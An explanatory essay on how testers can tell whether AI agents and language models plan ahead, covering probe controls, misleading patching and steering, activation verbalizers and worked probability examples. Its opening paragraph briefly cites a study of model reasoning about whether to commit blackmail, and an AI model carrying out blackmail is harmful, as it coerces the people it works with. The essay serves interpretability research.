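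A written plan may influence an agent's actions even if a particular edit to it has no effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined sentences in models' reasoning about whether to commit blackmail or report wrongdoing. Edits written by hand or taken from another model had little effect on what the models did, but alternative sentences that the model itself generated at the same point had much larger effects. An edit may have little effect because it is unlike what the model would write, so a tester should try the model's own alternatives before concluding that the text doesn't influence its actions.

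An agent can also write a plan that seems to compare possible futures without comparing them. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on examples in which a prediction of what will happen comes before each action. When they introduced these examples only in the last stages of training, the model learned to write such predictions but not to make them accurate. Testers can therefore check whether an agent's written predictions come true. If the agent also states its chance of success, q, they can score that forecast with (q − I)², where I is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that states a 90% chance scores 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails, so a high average means its forecasts are poor.

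### Reading unwritten plans in frontier models

A model may also have a plan that it never writes down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a way to turn activations into ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. A second, the reconstructor, has to recreate the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two together, so the verbalizer learns to write descriptions that preserve as much information as possible.

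Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the Claude 3.5 Haiku used in the earlier rhyme experiments. While Opus was completing a couplet, descriptions of its activations showed it planning to end the line with "rabbit" before it wrote the word. This is some of the first published evidence of an unwritten plan in a model that capable.

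On its own, the example shows only that the rhyme is represented inside the model, not that the model uses it. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but these can still contain false statements. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it might guess a likely rhyme from information about the first line, as a reader could. A useful control would be to test whether the verbalizer predicts the rhyme better than another model guessing from the text so far. "Rabbit" is also the word Haiku planned in the couplet published in 2025, so Opus may have seen that example in training. A new couplet would avoid this problem.

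The same tools can be used to edit a plan the model hasn't written out. *VERS* (2026) tests this kind of edit on a model's reasoning. The researchers edit the description of an activation, turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and add a small multiple of the difference to the model. They check whether the next paragraph begins with doubt, as in "Wait". At higher strengths even their control edits suppressed doubt, so they used a low strength, where the effect could depend on the edit's content. A tester could also change "rabbit" to "habit" in the description of Opus's activations at the line break. If Opus is writing towards the planned word, both the rhyme and the words before it should change.

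## Combining the tests into a verdict

If someone made that edit to Opus's activations and the line ended in "habit", the result would suggest a plan, but the edit might have produced "habit" by a route the model never normally uses. Every test has some weakness like this, so a verdict on an agent should rest on several tests with different weaknesses. The order below starts with the behavioural tests, which need no access to the network.

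| Step | Main controls |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Write down in advance which results would count against it |
| 2. Build the strongest rival that uses only habits | Run the rival through the same tests as the agent |
| 3. Change the worth of an outcome, then change the route | Check that the agent registered each change |
| 4. Probe for the plan | Probes on raw input, on an untrained network and on arbitrary labels; cases that need no plan |
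| 5. Intervene on the plan | Random directions of equal size; a patch of the whole state at the same place |
| 6. Check that the agent carries out the whole changed plan | Absolute rates beside ratios |
| 7. Repeat on cases that played no part in finding the effect | Fix all settings first; count only independent cases |

### The claim and its rival

A testable claim specifies both the kind of planning and the situations the claim covers. One such claim is that an agent chooses its first turn in unfamiliar mazes by working out where each turn leads. Jacopin wrote down the criteria for the main rhyme experiments before running them, and labelled a later recount exploratory because its criteria came after the data.

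The rival should explain everything people have already seen the agent do. In a two-step task, it might treat the last trial's result as a cue. In a maze with a few familiar goals, it might cache separate values for each goal. It's best to build the rival and test it, because a test that it usually passes can't support the claim, and its pass rate shows how strongly a pass by the real agent does.

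### Changes of value and route

An agent that adapts when an outcome loses its value but not when a route changes probably relies on a successor representation. If it adapts to neither, the tester should first check whether it registered the changes. *The evaluation of devaluation* warns that researchers may mistake goal-directed actions for habits when the devaluation was inadequate.

The tester should report the two results separately, since even tests designed to reveal the same thing can give conflicting results. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared a task that devalued outcomes with one that changed which response was correct. When people had only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they made more habitual responses in the second task. With more time, habitual responses became rarer in that task and more common in the devaluation task.

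### Controls for probes

The next step is to look for a plan inside the network. This is worth doing even if the agent failed the behavioural tests, because it may form a plan that something else overrides.

A probe on the raw input shows how much the probe can work out by itself. A probe on an untrained network shows how much comes from the network's design, such as the map-like memory of the Sokoban agents. A probe on cases that need no plan, such as the general text that Ma and Rui used, shows how well it can predict the future without one.

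A probe may also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types from the activations of ELMo, an early language network. They then gave every distinct word an arbitrary type, the same wherever it appeared, and trained the probes again. A probe can learn arbitrary types only by memorising them. They call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*.

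| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the second is much better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change which layer looks most promising. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% versus 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0).

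The control's arbitrary labels should keep any pattern that a probe could exploit without reading the plan. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted success from a model's activations at different positions in its reasoning. Some positions had higher success rates than others, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among examples at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat their controls. A tester could likewise shuffle a Sokoban square's labels between levels. The real probe would then have to beat a control probe that can use only the agent's usual push direction from that square.

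An untrained network is still needed as a baseline when probes are also tested on arbitrary labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on arbitrary labels fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random network instead of a trained one. These scores therefore depend on the network's activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise.

### How patching and steering can mislead

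Patching is meant to show what a network normally does but, like strong steering, it can put the network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose the activations of two units always fall within a circle of radius 1, and that one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). A tester who combines the first number from one with the second from the other gets (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods all produced activations outside the normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can switch on computations that the network never normally uses.

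Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the best-known example. They studied how GPT-2 completes sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands something to someone, so the right last word is "Mary". They trained a direction in one part of the network so that patching along it would make the model favour "John". This patch removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. But replacing all the activations in that part, including those along the direction, slightly strengthened the preference.

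Makelov and colleagues use a toy network to explain how this can happen. The network has three units and outputs its input. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 doesn't affect it. The misleading direction changes units 1 and 2 by equal amounts.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
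| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 3, with units 1 and 2 copied from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 3, patched from input 5 along the misleading direction | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The last patch makes the output 5 because the difference in unit 1 switches on unit 2, which is inactive in every normal run. This makes the direction appear to carry the input. Copying both units in full has no effect, which shows that the appearance is misleading.

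Makelov and colleagues tested their GPT-2 direction by removing the part of it that doesn't reach later layers. The direction's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The effect of a direction elsewhere in the network, which passed their other checks, fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also compares trained directions with patches of the whole state at the same place. It notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than the whole patch, so a larger effect is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a result is misleading. It also cites other researchers' reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

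Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to see when the problem arises. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts. When they trained directions to change a pronoun, 81% to 100% of the successes relied mainly on the hidden pathways, except with pathways designed to keep every unit within its normal range. Checking whether the changed activations looked normal didn't help, because on this task the misleading successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were.

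The results for unmodified models are more reassuring, since at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions seemed to depend on units outside their normal range. But the same check flagged at most 2.6% of successes through the pathways that stayed within range, so it could have missed many similar cases. A whole-state patch from a real run is safer than a trained direction, and a tester who trains a direction should report the results of both.

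Steering needs a comparison with random directions of the same size. Jacopin found that random features had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, as the rhyme feature did, so the location of the effect was not evidence of a plan. The size of the effect was more informative. In Gemma 2 2B, the rhyme feature raised its word's probability to 48%, while no random feature raised the word it most promoted above 0.0004%.

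At the place where Jacopin's intervention worked, the features it was meant to suppress were already inactive, so suppressing them pushed the activations in the opposite direction instead of removing anything. Ablation can remove too little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. The network may hold the same information along other directions, so a tester should train a new probe after the ablation to see whether the plan is still readable.

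### Checking the whole course of action

If the tester edits the agent's plan from food to water, the tester should check that the agent takes every turn to the water and then drinks, because a changed first turn alone could be a simple reaction to the edit. For a stricter test, the tester could also block the new route partway. An agent planning for water should find a detour, while one that the edit has pushed into a practised routine probably won't.

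A poor measure of success can reverse the result. When Jacopin steered at the line break, slightly more lines ended in the injected rhyme, but most of those lines already contained the injected word. After Jacopin excluded lines with that word anywhere before the last word, steering reduced the number ending in the rhyme from 20 to 4.

Ratios also need absolute figures beside them. One of Jacopin's interventions made a word 157 times as likely, but the word's probability was still only 0.00045%.

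### New cases and how to count them

Searching through many layers, features and strengths will turn up some effects by chance. The best strength in Jacopin's experiments varied from 1 to 25 between set-ups, so a tester has many opportunities to find a setting that works only by luck. The final test should use new cases, with the settings fixed beforehand.

Variations on the same case are not fully independent. Bush and colleagues made each set of 200 steering levels by rotating and mirroring 25 original levels. This is a good check that the effect doesn't depend on one direction of movement, but gives less evidence than 200 unrelated levels would. Ma and Rui's figure of 63% for the best single layer in Gemma-3-27B came from 100 lines but only five pairs of couplets, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. They treated the pair as the independent unit and got a 95% interval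 of 48% to 78%.

### What each pattern of results supports

| Pattern | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour, no plan found | The agent adapts, but it may use stored predictions, improvise or have a plan that the tests missed | Gemma 2 2B rhymes some couplets with no sign of a plan at the line break |
| Plan decodable but inert | Information about the future is present, but there is no evidence that the agent uses it there | Llama-3.1-70B at the line break |
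| Plan active but overridden | The agent can work out the better action, but something else decides what it does | Leela's network on the forgotten puzzles |
| All tests agree | The agent plans in the situations tested | Sokoban agents come closest, but nobody has varied how much reaching a target is worth |

The first pattern depends on the smallest effect the tests could have detected, so a tester should report its size. Jacopin describes the plan at the line break as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

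In the second pattern, the agent may use the same information somewhere else. Before calling a plan inert, a tester should patch every layer at the original place and try the other places where a probe can read the plan.

Establishing the third pattern requires evidence that the plan is still affecting the agent's computation, and preferably an intervention that lets the plan determine the action. The forgotten puzzles provide both. Sandmann and colleagues report that, in 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimates also favoured the correct move over the one it played.

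Overtrained mice showed a similar pattern in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They kept pressing a lever even when pressing made them lose rewards. When the researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum of similarly trained mice, the region damaged in the earlier rat experiment, the mice pressed less and earned more rewards.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Before testing, suppose the tester gives an agent a 0.3 probability of being a planner and a 0.7 probability of acting from habit. A planner passes the value test with probability 0.9 and a habit agent with probability 0.2. If the agent passes, the probability that it is a planner becomes

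(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66

The tester then changes the agent's representation of the food's worth and checks what it does. A planner passes this intervention test with probability 0.8 and a habit agent with probability 0.1. A second pass gives

(0.66 × 0.8) / (0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.1) = 0.94

This calculation assumes that a habit agent that passes the first test is no more likely than other habit agents to pass the second. But if the food was behind the left-hand door in both tests, an agent with the habit "go Right when food is bad" could pass both without representing where either door leads.

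Suppose that 300 of 1,000 agents are planners and 700 act from habit. On average, 216 planners pass both tests, and 140 habit agents pass the first. Suppose also that habit agents that pass the first test because of the flaw then pass the second as often as planners do.

| Habit agents that pass the value test because of the flaw | Planners that pass both | Habit agents that pass both | Probability that an agent that passes both is a planner |
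|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 14 | 0.94 |
| Half | 216 | 63 | 0.77 |
| All | 216 | 112 | 0.66 |

In the last row, the second test adds nothing to the first. The middle case is hard to notice if the tester looks at each test separately. If only 7 of the other 560 habit agents passed the intervention test, the overall pass rate for habit agents on that test would still be 10%. The tester should therefore run both tests on the same rivals and count how often they pass both. Putting the food behind the right-hand door in one of the tests would remove this particular flaw.

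A flawed test can also make a planner look like a habit agent. With the same numbers, an agent that fails the value test has a 0.05 probability of being a planner. But if half of all agents never register that the food has lost its value and keep their old choice, 165 planners and 630 habit agents fail, and the probability rises to 0.21.

### When control is mixed

The calculation treats every agent as either planning or acting from habit, but many agents do partly both. Tests of such an agent may give different results in different situations without any test being wrong. For example, in Hanna and Ameisen's study, noun features mattered for "an" but hardly for "a". When the middle-sized models got "an" wrong, they had far fewer of these features active than when they got it right.

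Animals also switch between goal-directed action and habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food by pressing a lever while a tone sounded. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought a chance to earn food, but remained goal-directed when only half of them did, even though the researchers matched the number of rewarded tones. A new setting or an unexpected reward could make a habit goal-directed again. Bouton concludes that forming a habit suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it.

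A tester should vary how familiar the situation is, how predictable the reward is and how much time the agent has. The most useful situations are ones where planning and habit lead to different actions. For each situation, the tester can report how often the agent takes the planned action, and whether changing the plan changes what it does.

Suppose an agent takes the planned action in 90% of such cases in new mazes and 20% in familiar ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 55%, which describes neither situation and would fall if the tester added more familiar mazes. It would be more useful to report that the agent usually finds a new route in an unfamiliar maze, but usually keeps to its practised route in a familiar one, even after the food there has lost its value.
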